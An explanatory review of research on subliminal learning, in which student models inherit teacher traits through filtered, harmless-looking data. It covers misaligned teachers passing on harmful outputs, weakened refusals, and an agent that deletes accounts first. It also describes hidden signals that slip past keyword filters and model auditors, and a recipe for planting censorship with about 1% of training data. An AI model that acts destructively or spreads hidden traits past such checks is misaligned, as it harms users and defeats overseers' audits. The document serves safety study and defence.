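Harmless text can also change a student through subliminal learning, in which the student may pick up the teacher's other traits from traces in the text that no reader could find. Researchers have demonstrated this convincingly, but only for a narrow range of traits.

### A preference learned from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in a 2025 preprint, which the journal Nature published in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Their main experiment makes both the teacher and the student from the same chat model. A follow-up paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), describes how it works:

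1. The researchers instruct the teacher to have a trait, such as being obsessed with cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that isn't a plain list of numbers.
4. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists. The researchers then ask it for its favorite animal.

When the teacher model had a preference for owls, its students named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 12%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Traits also passed through computer code and worked math problems.

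Misaligned teachers, which tend toward harmful behavior, produced a more worrying result. Nature Asia, a news service of the journal's publisher, reports that students trained on such a teacher's numbers produced harmful output, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. One student's answer gave Hughes's Live Science report its title, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

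Cloud and colleagues saw these effects mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, for example both GPT-4.1. They proved a theorem that helps explain why.

### The theorem about a shared starting point

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that the teacher and student have in common before either is changed. Giving the teacher its trait moves its weights by $\Delta_T$. Let $f(\theta)$ be the outputs of a model with weights $\theta$ on the training prompts, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights around $\theta_0$. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument. If the teacher has moved only a little, its outputs have changed by approximately

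$$f(\theta_0 + \Delta_T) - f(\theta_0) \approx J\Delta_T$$

The student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. With squared error as the loss and $\eta$ as the size of the step, its weights move by

$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\mathsf{T}}J\Delta_T$$

To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, one multiplies the two movements together:

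$$\Delta_T^{\mathsf{T}}\Delta_S \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The result is a square, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the prompts are about.

The intuition is that the teacher and student share the same wiring, so the same weights affect the same behaviors in both. A weight change that makes the teacher prefer owls also slightly changes the numbers it generates. Training the student to reproduce those numbers partly repeats that weight change. A model with different wiring could match the numbers by changing weights that have nothing to do with owls.

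One more step connects this to the trait itself. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait in a single small step of size $\epsilon$ that reduced some loss $L$, so that $\Delta_T = -\epsilon\nabla L(\theta_0)$. The student's step then changes the same loss by

$$L(\theta_0+\Delta_S) - L(\theta_0) \approx \nabla L(\theta_0)^{\mathsf{T}}\Delta_S \approx -\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \leq 0$$

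The student therefore gets better, or at least no worse, at something that doesn't appear in its training data. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a result of the same form for small image classifiers. Cloud and colleagues had already tested the idea on such a network by training a teacher to recognize handwritten digits, then training a student to match three extra outputs that had played no part in the teacher's training. The student recognized more than half of the digits, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

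The theorem requires both models to start from identical weights and to move so little that the straight-line approximation holds. Real training takes thousands of steps, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps keep pointing in the same direction. Zhang and Chen found that students of digit classifiers improved as the teacher moved further from the shared starting weights, then got worse as it moved further still.

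The trait must also affect the outputs that the student copies, because the square is zero if $J\Delta_T$ is zero. In another experiment by Zhang and Chen, the networks could recognize both digits and clothing, and the teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals. The students learned only from the teacher's outputs for digits. In a small, simple network, the student confused the two about 41% as often as the teacher did. In two networks of a type designed for images, almost none of the confusion passed to the student, even though the student and teacher had the same starting point.

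The theorem also leaves open whether traits can pass between models that don't share a starting point. It gives a condition under which traits can pass, but doesn't show that the condition is necessary.

### Learning the teacher's steering vector

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait inside actual language models. A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that shifts its behavior when someone adds it, much as adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse. The researchers computed one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

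$$\mathbf{v}_T = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{h}_0(s_{\text{cat}}, x) - \mathbf{h}_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big], \qquad \mathbf{v}_S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{h}_S(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - \mathbf{h}_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_0$ is the original model's activation, $\mathbf{h}_S$ is the student's, and $x$ is a request for numbers. The instruction $s_{\text{cat}}$ tells the model to love cats, and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ is a neutral instruction. So $\mathbf{v}_T$ is the average effect of the cat instruction on the teacher, and $\mathbf{v}_S$ is the average effect of training on the student.

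As the student trained, its activations shifted more and more in the direction of $\mathbf{v}_T$. Training on numbers from a neutral teacher produced hardly any such shift. Blank and colleagues then intervened on the vectors to test whether they were responsible for the trait:

- When they removed $\mathbf{v}_T$ from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student, although the teacher still had its instruction to love cats.
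- When they added $\mathbf{v}_T$ to a model with no such instruction, its numbers did pass on the preference.
- When they undid the student's shift along $\mathbf{v}_S$, more than half of its acquired preference disappeared.

The vector also helps predict which traits will pass to students. For four of the 16 animals tested in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the vector never made the model name the animal, and students didn't acquire a preference for any of those four. This explanation is incomplete, though, because undoing the shift doesn't remove the whole preference.

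It also suggests why a different model might not pick up the trait. Adding a cat vector makes a model talk about cats, an effect many models would share. It also slightly changes the odds of particular numbers, in ways that depend on accidents of that model's training. The filter removes the talk about cats but leaves these changes in the numbers. For a copy of the same model, learning the vector is an easy way to reproduce the changes, and the liking for cats comes with it. A different model would have to reproduce them some other way. Consistent with this, adding Qwen's own vectors made Qwen better at predicting the numbers a Qwen teacher wrote, but adding the vectors of OLMo, an open model from another developer, made OLMo worse at predicting those same numbers.

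Most of the numbers carry no useful signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues on "divergence tokens", the few tokens where teachers with different traits would choose differently. If a cat-loving and an owl-loving teacher continue the same partial list, they would choose the same next token at most positions, so a student can't learn from those tokens which teacher wrote the list. When Schrodi and colleagues left the divergence tokens out of the student's loss, most of the transfer disappeared. The two accounts are compatible, because a small push along a vector changes the output only where the model was already close to choosing a different token.

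Blank and colleagues also thought that the effect depended on how the student was trained, because they found it only with LoRA and with optimizers that adjust the step size separately for each weight. Later experiments on a much smaller model produced it without either, so a developer can't rule it out by choosing a different training method.

### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran those later experiments, reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, to find out how much a teacher and student must have in common. (This is not the Tang of Tang and Yen.) They used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, because these include versions that differ in just one respect. Some pairs have the same initialization, meaning the random weights a model has before training, but were trained on their text in a different order. Others were trained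 on the same text in the same order but had different initializations.

These models have had no chat training, so they complete sentences instead of answering questions. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the chosen animal. The teacher then wrote number sequences, and the student trained on 10,000 of them. The researchers measured the probability the student assigned to the animal on 50 new sentences. Each student had a control trained the same way on numbers from the unaltered teacher.

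Tang and colleagues trained about 72,000 students this way, varying the settings for both teachers and students. They thought transfer between different models might appear only under some settings, and an average would then hide it. So they counted the students that beat *every* control for the same pair of models and the same animal, not only their own control.

Some students would beat every control by luck. To find out how many, the researchers took each group of runs with the same pair of models and the same student settings, and relabeled one run at random as the control. They repeated this shuffle 20,000 times. If the teacher's preference made no difference, the relabeling would leave the count about the same. For pairs with different architectures, 774 of 5,520 students beat every control. Only 5% of the shuffles gave a count above 229, and none reached 774.

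In the results table, the gain is the student's probability for the animal minus its own control's, in percentage points. The median covers only the students that beat every control.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
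| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different initialization and training text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

In every row, more students beat the controls than chance would explain. A preference can therefore pass between a teacher and student that differ in initialization, training text, size or architecture. But the transfer is usually tiny unless they are the same model. Even the median of 2.5 points for different architectures overstates the typical transfer, because it leaves out the 86% of students that failed to beat every control. That row also covers only a preference for dogs, while the first row averages over four animals. For dogs alone, the same-model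 median was 49.0.

The results don't conflict with the theorem, in which $\theta_0$ is the last point at which the teacher and student were identical. Most of these pairs were either never identical or identical only before any training. Sharing an initialization still helped in Pythia but made no detectable difference in OLMo.

Tang and colleagues also found that how often the teacher used each number is a signal simple enough for different models to share. They replaced the numbers in the training lists with random draws that matched only these frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. The new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the same-model preference in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Larger chat models seem to rely more on order. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its replies, transfer in GPT-4.1 nano dropped sharply.

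### Why an earlier test found no transfer

Blank and colleagues also trained students on numbers generated by a different model, using 7-billion-parameter chat versions of OLMo and Qwen. They tested three animals, with each model as the teacher in turn, and the students didn't pick up the teacher's preference. With an OLMo teacher that loved cats, the Qwen student named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. They also tested students within the teacher's own Qwen family. When the student was identical to the teacher, the rate at which it named the teacher's preferred animal rose from 2.0% to 67.7% on average. For students of four other sizes, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

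Several differences could explain why Tang and colleagues found transfer and Blank and colleagues didn't. The most important is probably the number of attempts. Blank and colleagues report six combinations of teacher, student and animal between OLMo and Qwen, apparently with one student for each. If only 14% of students showed an effect, there would be about a 40% chance that none of the six would show one.

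Blank and colleagues compared each student with the same model before training, but training on numbers can itself change a model's favorite animals. The Qwen student of an OLMo that favored tigers named tigers less often after training, down from 8.4% to 2.6%. The teacher's preference could still have made that rate two points higher than it would otherwise have been, and only a comparison with a control student trained on a neutral OLMo's numbers would reveal this.

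Training time may also have mattered. Transfer between different Pythia models was still growing after 20 passes through the data, while Blank and colleagues' main Qwen experiments used two. Training that long also made the Pythia students worse at modeling ordinary text, so a developer would be unlikely to do it.

Tang and colleagues are right that transfer between different models is possible, but Blank and colleagues' result is the better guide to what will usually happen when a student trains on another model's numbers. That is reassuring for the most common use of distillation, in which a small student learns from a large teacher and so can't have the same weights. The risk is greater when a developer trains one version of a model on data written by another version.

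### On-policy distillation is more consistent

Preferences passed much more reliably when Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation. Their teachers learned the preference from documents that treated, for example, people's love of bears as common knowledge. The student then trained on its own continuations of ordinary web pages, encyclopedia entries and similar texts, after the researchers removed any text that mentioned the animal.

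Among the Pythia models in the first four rows of the table, every student had a stronger preference than its control. Students that were the same model as their teacher did not consistently learn more. The researchers also tested 30 pairings of different models, mostly Pythias with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but also Pythia with OLMo and two generations of Qwen. The student picked up the preference for bears in 26 of these pairings. In 13 of the 30, it learned more from the different model than from a teacher made from its own starting model.

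This works so well partly because the data are in fact related to the trait. The text never mentions bears, but the student also learns from the probability the teacher assigns to "bear" at every position. In one teacher that favored bears, words for the animal were among the ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the unaltered model. The researchers also tested a version of the loss that used only those top ten tokens. When they excluded the names of ten animals from it, transfer fell sharply, and it almost vanished between models of two different sizes. Some transfer remained between identical models, although the loss may still have included a few words related to bears.

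So filtering only the text used for on-policy distillation leaves much of the signal in place. Measuring the strength of a teacher's preference also isn't enough to predict how much of it students will acquire. When Tang and colleagues put the sentences about bears at the start of each document instead of the end, the teacher's preference for bears was about as strong, but its students acquired much less of it.

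### Preferences in ordinary prose

Number lists are a demanding test because they can carry far less meaning than ordinary prose. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text.

It's harder to tell whether such transfer is subliminal, because no filter can guarantee that an essay contains no trace of the teacher's preferences, whereas a program can check that a reply contains only numbers. If a teacher that prefers tigers uses slightly fiercer words, a student from any model family could learn the preference from those words. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, since most distillation data is prose, code or reasoning, and the student acquires the preference either way.

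Blank and colleagues found that the same-model mechanism can also work in prose. They had a tiger-loving Llama model paraphrase a standard set of instructions and answers, then used another model to remove subtle references to tigers. A second copy of the same Llama model still acquired the preference, and the steering vector again accounted for most of the effect.

### From animals to refusals

Nearly all of these experiments are about favorite animals, with a few on trees, colors and emotions. They don't show that refusals pass to students through unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues describe the traits they chose as simplistic, according to Nature Asia. Their experiments with misaligned teachers are the most relevant to refusals, but a model's tendency toward harm can change without a consistent change in its refusals, as it did in Tang and Yen's students.

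Refusals could plausibly pass through unrelated data. The refusal direction is a steering vector, and Blank and colleagues found that students reliably learn a steered teacher's vector, even a random one. Experiments such as König and colleagues' test this directly by using teachers with deliberately weakened refusals.

A student that picks up the subject of its teacher's preference doesn't always learn whether the teacher likes or dislikes it. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat lovers named cats 42% of the time and students of the cat haters 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did make a difference with other traits. Students of a teacher that loved the color crimson named it as their favorite 65% of the time, compared with 3% when the teacher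 hated it.

Students can also pick up a trait related to the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested preferences for colors, cities and animals, always using a student made from the same model as its teacher. In 75.3% of cases, some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's trait did. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

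If a teacher prefers emerald and its student comes to prefer green, the student has still learned roughly the right preference. A similar error with refusals could reverse the effect on safety. A student that picked up only its teacher's focus on dangerous requests might become more likely to refuse them or more likely to answer them.

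## Weakened refusals and destructive habits passed on by compromised teachers

A student that picks up a liking for owls does no harm, but in 2026 two teams gave their teachers faults that would matter in a real product. One team weakened its teachers' refusals, and the other trained an agent to delete things. Both then trained students only on harmless-looking output from these teachers, and the students became less safe. The size of the effect is hard to estimate, partly because students trained in the same way can turn out very differently.

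### Teachers with weakened refusals

König and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction in each of two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, to five different degrees. This gave them five increasingly compliant teachers per model, and they kept the intact model as a sixth. The teachers answered the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The researchers threw out repetitive or broken answers and kept a prompt only if both the weakened teacher and the intact one had answered it properly.

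They trained one student on each teacher's answers. Every student started as an intact copy of its teacher's model, the setup in which subliminal learning works best. GPT-4.1 then judged the students' responses to 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench.

The transfer ratio compares the damage in the student with the damage in the teacher:

$$\tau = \frac{A_S^{\text{weak}} - A_S^{\text{intact}}}{A_T^{\text{weak}} - A_T^{\text{intact}}}$$

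Here $A_T$ is a teacher's attack success rate and $A_S$ is the rate of the student that learned from it. The most strongly weakened Qwen teacher gave harmful answers to 92% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the intact one. Their students did so for 60% and 6%:

$$\tau = \frac{60 - 6}{92 - 4} = \frac{54}{88} \approx 0.61$$

The student therefore inherited about three fifths of its teacher's loss of safety by training on answers to harmless questions. The table gives attack success rates for all the teachers and students.

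| Weakening | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Ratio | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| 1 (mildest) | 4% | 3% | 0.33 | 5% | 7% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| 4 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| 5 (strongest) | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

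The ratios in the mildest row are meaningless. Qwen's 1.00 comes from one extra harmful answer by the student and one by the teacher.

The students began as copies of the intact teachers, so they had the same rates before training. Training on an intact teacher's answers raised Qwen's rate only from 4% to 6% and Llama's from 1% to 2%, so ordinary fine-tuning damage can't explain a rate of 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the student with that rate is 49.7% to 69.4%, far above the control student's 2.8% to 12.5%. Other experiments found much more damage from harmless data, but these control students were learning answers much like those they would have given anyway.

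### Qwen's steady rise and Llama's threshold

Qwen's students became steadily less safe as their teachers did. Llama's students hardly changed until the fourth degree of weakening, when the rate reached 25%, clearly above the control's 2%. König and colleagues describe this as a threshold and suggest that Llama's refusal training is stronger, so it fails only when the teacher's influence is large enough to overcome it.

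Mildly weakened teachers may leave too little trace in their answers for any student to learn from. The researchers dispute this, saying that Qwen's students picked up the weakness at the two mildest degrees of weakening. But those students scored 7% and 12%, and with 100 prompts neither score is clearly different from the control's 6%.

The third degree is better evidence of a threshold. The Llama and Qwen teachers were similarly damaged, at 45% and 59%, yet Qwen's student reached 25% and Llama's only 5%. If Llama's student had absorbed a quarter of its teacher's damage, as it did at the next degree, it would have scored about 13%. The 95% interval around 5% runs from roughly 2% to 11%, so the threshold is probably not just a result of having few test prompts. It could still be an accident of training, because König and colleagues trained only one student per degree. They also report no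 results between the third and fourth degrees, where the Llama teacher's rate jumped from 45% to 94%.

They also didn't test a teacher disturbed along a random direction. Any disturbance might make a teacher's answers slightly odd, and training on them might loosen a student's refusals even if the disturbance had nothing to do with refusing. Llama's results at the strongest degree are especially doubtful because 19% of the teacher's outputs were gibberish or otherwise broken. The researchers regard the fourth degree, with 1% broken outputs and a ratio of 0.25, as more reliable. Qwen's teachers produced no broken outputs at any degree.

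It's also uncertain how hidden the signal was. A teacher that is less likely to refuse may add fewer warnings to its harmless answers, and a student could learn to do the same from the visible text. König and colleagues filtered out faulty answers but didn't compare the wording of the rest.

These results come from two 7-billion-parameter models, each teaching a copy of itself, and a single automated judge scored them with no human check. We can't use these ratios to predict what happens when a company distills a competitor's chatbot into an unrelated model.

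### An agent that deletes first

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 150 tasks to favor deletion. This teacher wrote 400 short plans for 60 safe tasks, such as recording the results of a load test. A filter removed every plan containing a deletion keyword, which left 145 plans on average. They then trained the student, an unaltered copy of the same Llama, on the remaining plans.

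The researchers tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks. In one, the student was told only that an account "has unusual login activity". It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials across the tasks, compared with 1.2% for its starting model.

That 35.5% is the average for three students trained in the same way with different random seeds, which scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. An experiment with only one of these students could have shown a large effect or a modest one. The same caution applies to König and colleagues' results, which come from single students.

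The gap also depends on the choices available. When the researchers offered only one harmless alternative, the starting model was destructive 77.2% of the time and the student 82.7%.

The 100% student deletion rate still in circulation comes from the workshop abstract of *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, which reports it against a baseline of 5%. That figure was based on an earlier, smaller evaluation. The revised paper replaces it with 35.5%, based on 1,500 trials.

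### How much of the effect is about deletion

Some of the increase comes from the teacher's habit of acting without investigating, rather than from its tendency to delete things. Its plans averaged 9 to 14 words, compared with about 65 for the original Llama, and went straight to an action. A student that learns this habit will sometimes choose a destructive action.

To measure this, Dang and colleagues trained a "format-matched" teacher on the same number of tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions instead of deletions. They trained another teacher on random harmless tasks. Students of the format-matched teacher chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials, compared with 16.4% for students of the random-task teacher. So the style of the plans could account for about 6 to 15 points of the 34-point increase.

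A further test let the agents investigate before acting and actually ran their tool calls. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Destructive action first | Episodes ending in irreversible destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the format-matched teacher | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

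The paper's best evidence comes from when the agents could look into a problem before acting. Both control students went back to choosing destructive actions about as rarely as the starting model, but the deletion-prone teacher's student still chose them 20 points more often than the format-matched student.

The student learned to act destructively by default in unclear situations, but it largely obeyed explicit prohibitions. When a task said that an account was under a legal hold, for example, students were destructive in 0% to 3% of trials in nearly every test. The student's scores on general knowledge, science and math also stayed close to the starting model's. A standard check of skills and refusals might therefore have missed the habit.

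Transfer also appeared in larger models. Students with 14 billion parameters chose a destructive action first in 33.1% of trials, up from 3.8%, and students with 32 billion did so in 22.8%, up from 6.6%.

The evidence for transfer between different models is weak. Qwen students of the Llama teacher averaged 25.5% across three runs, compared with 16.2% before training. The individual runs gave 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so one student became much less destructive. The average increase of nine points is also within the range that the two control teachers, which had no bias toward deletion, produced in Llama students.

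The researchers trained one teacher to be destructive mainly when a trigger phrase was present. Its students showed no sign of this habit, possibly because the teacher had learned it less firmly.

### Why the filter and the auditor found nothing

Keyword filters are crude, so Dang and colleagues added a second model to read each plan and flag any hint of destruction. In a small check, it caught all five destructive plans that avoided the keywords and passed all three harmless ones. It then removed one of 1,200 plans, which called a function for purging records. The new students averaged 41.8%, slightly worse than before. Removing that plan changed one student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%, which is more a sign of unstable training than of anything special about the plan.

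The auditor judged each plan by what it proposed, which was misleading because the plans that survived the filter used less drastic tools than the format-matched teacher's plans did. A student that only copied the surviving plans should have become more cautious. The short, abrupt style was easy to detect, but the control teachers wrote in the same style.

Another possibility is that the filter created the signal. In the three main runs, it removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans, and almost none of the control teachers' plans. Some tasks lost all their plans, leaving 22, 52 and 38 of the original 60 tasks. The set of surviving tasks therefore depended on the teacher's habit, even though every remaining plan was harmless. If the paper lists the runs in the same order throughout, the student was more destructive in runs where the filter removed more of the teacher's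 plans.

That pattern could also arise because a teacher with a stronger habit would lose more plans to the filter and might also influence its student more. Across all the conditions, the correlation isn't statistically significant, and the habit still passed between the larger models, where the filter kept most of the data. Dang and colleagues couldn't determine what transmitted the habit.

### Other attempts to clean the data

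Filtering a teacher's answers by meaning has failed in other settings too. In *Mechanist* (2026), a teacher trained to behave unsafely in a chemistry laboratory answered questions about laboratory safety, and GPT-4o removed every answer it judged unsafe. A student trained on the remaining answers still gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 20.3% before training and 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher. The lower rate with the ordinary teacher makes it unlikely that fine-tuning alone caused the increase.

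Filtering did no better with on-policy distillation. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* used teachers trained to give harmful answers on one narrow kind of task, such as medical advice. A judge screened the students' own answers to unrelated prompts before training and discarded 15% to 20% of them. Afterward, Llama gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time with the filter and 39.3% without it, and the results for Qwen and OLMo were just as close.

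The subject of the prompts made more difference. When Llama students trained on their teachers' answers to prompts about many everyday subjects, 57.6% of their test answers were misaligned. When they trained on answers to math problems, the figure was 25.6%, even though they saw over six times as many examples. The original Llama's rate was 6.7% and the teachers' was 83.3%. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who wants only a teacher's math ability, but it doesn't make an unsafe teacher acceptable.

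Rewriting the data doesn't reliably help either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that preferences for animals passed through faithful paraphrases, even when the text contradicted those preferences. Tang and Yen had three other models reword the answers of their harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers, then trained three students on each version. In all nine combinations of rewording model and student, the student trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers remained more cautious.

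Tang and Yen had more success when they computed the loss without the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen differently. The gap between the students' rates of harm avoidance fell from 23.5 to 9.5 points for IBM's Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens didn't help. But this method needs a second teacher with the opposite tendency, which a developer who doesn't suspect a problem won't have.

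Filters can also miss faults that are visible in the text. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues found in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) that planted biases got past several kinds of filter and became more common in the student than in the teacher.

The fault seems easier to find in the finished student than in its training data. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared the next-word probabilities of students with those of control students. The word for the planted trait was among the five most suspicious in all 32 students tested, although screening the data before training had missed it. Dang and colleagues likewise recommend testing the teacher and the student in ambiguous situations.

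According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing methods of preventing subliminal learning require knowing which trait is being passed on. This is less of a problem for refusals, because any developer can think to test the student with harmful requests, but a habit of deleting accounts is much harder to anticipate.

### Whether safe behavior passes on in the same way

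If an unsafe teacher can weaken a student's refusals through harmless text, a safe teacher might strengthen them the same way. Under the theorem about shared starting weights, the student moves toward the teacher whether the teacher's traits are good or bad. But neither König's team nor Dang's showed that a safe teacher's harmless outputs can give refusals to a student that lacked them.

König and colleagues tested only teachers with weakened refusals, and all their students could already refuse. Dang and colleagues came closer to testing whether students inherit safe behavior, using a format-matched teacher that preferred reversible actions. On tasks that called for deletion, its students took a reversible action instead in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the starting model. However, the filter removed only destructive actions, so the students could still copy reversible ones from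 the training data.

Tang and Yen's experiment is the clearest case of influence in both directions. Their students trained on correct answers to science and other technical questions, and none started from the same model as the teacher. The table shows how often each student avoided harm in workplace scenarios.

| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
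|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

These results are for the Qwen3-32B teachers. With teachers made from a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and Granite's three students barely differed.

Refusals didn't follow the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 34.1% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests before training and 40.7% after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher. But the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers complied with nearly the same share of those requests, 30.7% and 31.4%. Their students had almost no difference in refusals to pick up, so this result doesn't show that refusals can't be inherited.

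*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* found that safety was easier to pass on than misalignment. Training on an aligned teacher's answers to ordinary prompts cut the rate of misaligned answers from 75.3% to 0.4% in Llama students and from 70.1% to 0.6% in Qwen students. No student of a misaligned teacher became as misaligned as its teacher.

But those Llama and Qwen students had been through full safety training before the researchers misaligned them, and their teacher was the same model before misalignment. The students were therefore recovering something they had recently lost, which the researchers suggest as a reason for the difference. The recovery may not have depended on a hidden signal either, because fine-tuning on openly good answers from almost any subject had the same effect. The researchers also measured harmful or misleading answers in general, not refusals.

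Some evidence points the other way. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that a safe model trained repeatedly on its own safe answers can become less safe. They leave open whether such training worsens alignment more readily than it improves it.

Reversing König and colleagues' experiment would directly test whether a student can inherit refusals from harmless text. A raw model that had never learned to refuse would train on harmless answers from its own chat version, and a control student would train on answers from the same chat version with its refusals suppressed. If the first student then refused more harmful requests than the control, it would have inherited refusals from harmless text. The effect could well be smaller than in the original experiment, because a raw model would have to learn to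 refuse from scratch, while weakening a student's refusals only requires disturbing behavior it already has. Until someone runs that test, a developer who distills only a chatbot's harmless answers into a raw model has no good reason to expect the model to inherit the chatbot's refusals.

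## Whether DeepSeek's political refusals pass to its students

If a student refuses to write ransomware, it's hard to tell whether it learned this from its teacher, because its starting model would usually have refused too. DeepSeek's models also avoid questions about Chinese politics that Western models answer. If a DeepSeek student built from a Western model starts avoiding the same questions, it probably learned to do so from its teacher, because ordinary fine-tuning often weakens existing refusals but is unlikely to stop a model from discussing topics like Taiwan.

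So far, DeepSeek's students have mostly kept answering the political questions that DeepSeek refuses. But very few censored answers in the training data are enough to change this, and a student of another Chinese model picked up a pro-Beijing slant from data that hardly mentioned China.

### Questions that R1 avoids and its students answer

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected questions that R1 censors and other models don't. An existing set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese politics was unsuitable because OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined about 83% of them. Many asked for something harmful and merely mentioned China. The researchers instead gathered questions from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They dropped any question that one of three Western models flagged as unsafe and kept those that R1 censored, which left 10,030 in English.

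R1 openly refused only 2.7% of these questions. It gave the other 97.3% a stock answer favorable to China, such as the claim that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. It skipped its usual reasoning trace in both cases. Most of R1's political "refusals" are therefore evasions, so a tester who searched for apologies would miss nearly all of them.

The six students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the questions, or about 15 to 30 each. Most of the censored questions were about the Tiananmen Square massacre. In one case, a student identified itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its reasoning trace and then refused. Naseh and colleagues think a few censored answers may have ended up in the training samples.

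The students seem to have inherited almost none of R1's censorship, but it's unclear how much there was to inherit, because they learned from an unfinished version of R1 and the researchers tested only the finished one. R1 may have acquired much of its censorship after it had generated the students' samples. DeepSeek's V3, which supplied some of the samples, censored 13.4% of the same questions. The choice of questions also exaggerates the contrast between the finished R1 and the students, since the set includes only questions that R1 censored.

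Whether R1 censors its answers also depends on the task. It showed no sign of censorship when the researchers asked it to summarize or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. A developer could therefore collect R1's summaries and translations of politically sensitive texts as training data without including any censored answers.

### How few censored answers it takes

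Naseh and colleagues then tried to pass the censorship on deliberately. They took 1,000 reasoning examples from an existing distillation dataset, added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B chat model on the mixture for five passes. They tested each student on 200 other questions about Taiwan. If $k$ is the number of censored answers, their share of the training data is

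$$s = \frac{k}{1000 + k}$$

| Censored answers added | Share of the data | Taiwan questions censored |
|---|---|---|
| 10, picked at random | 1.0% | 82.0% |
| 10, from ten different subtopics | 1.0% | 84.5% |
| 10, all with the same refusal | 1.0% | 98.5% |
| 30, picked at random | 2.9% | 95.5% |

With 1% of the data censored, the student avoided more than four in five questions, so censoring less than 1% must be enough to make it avoid half of them.

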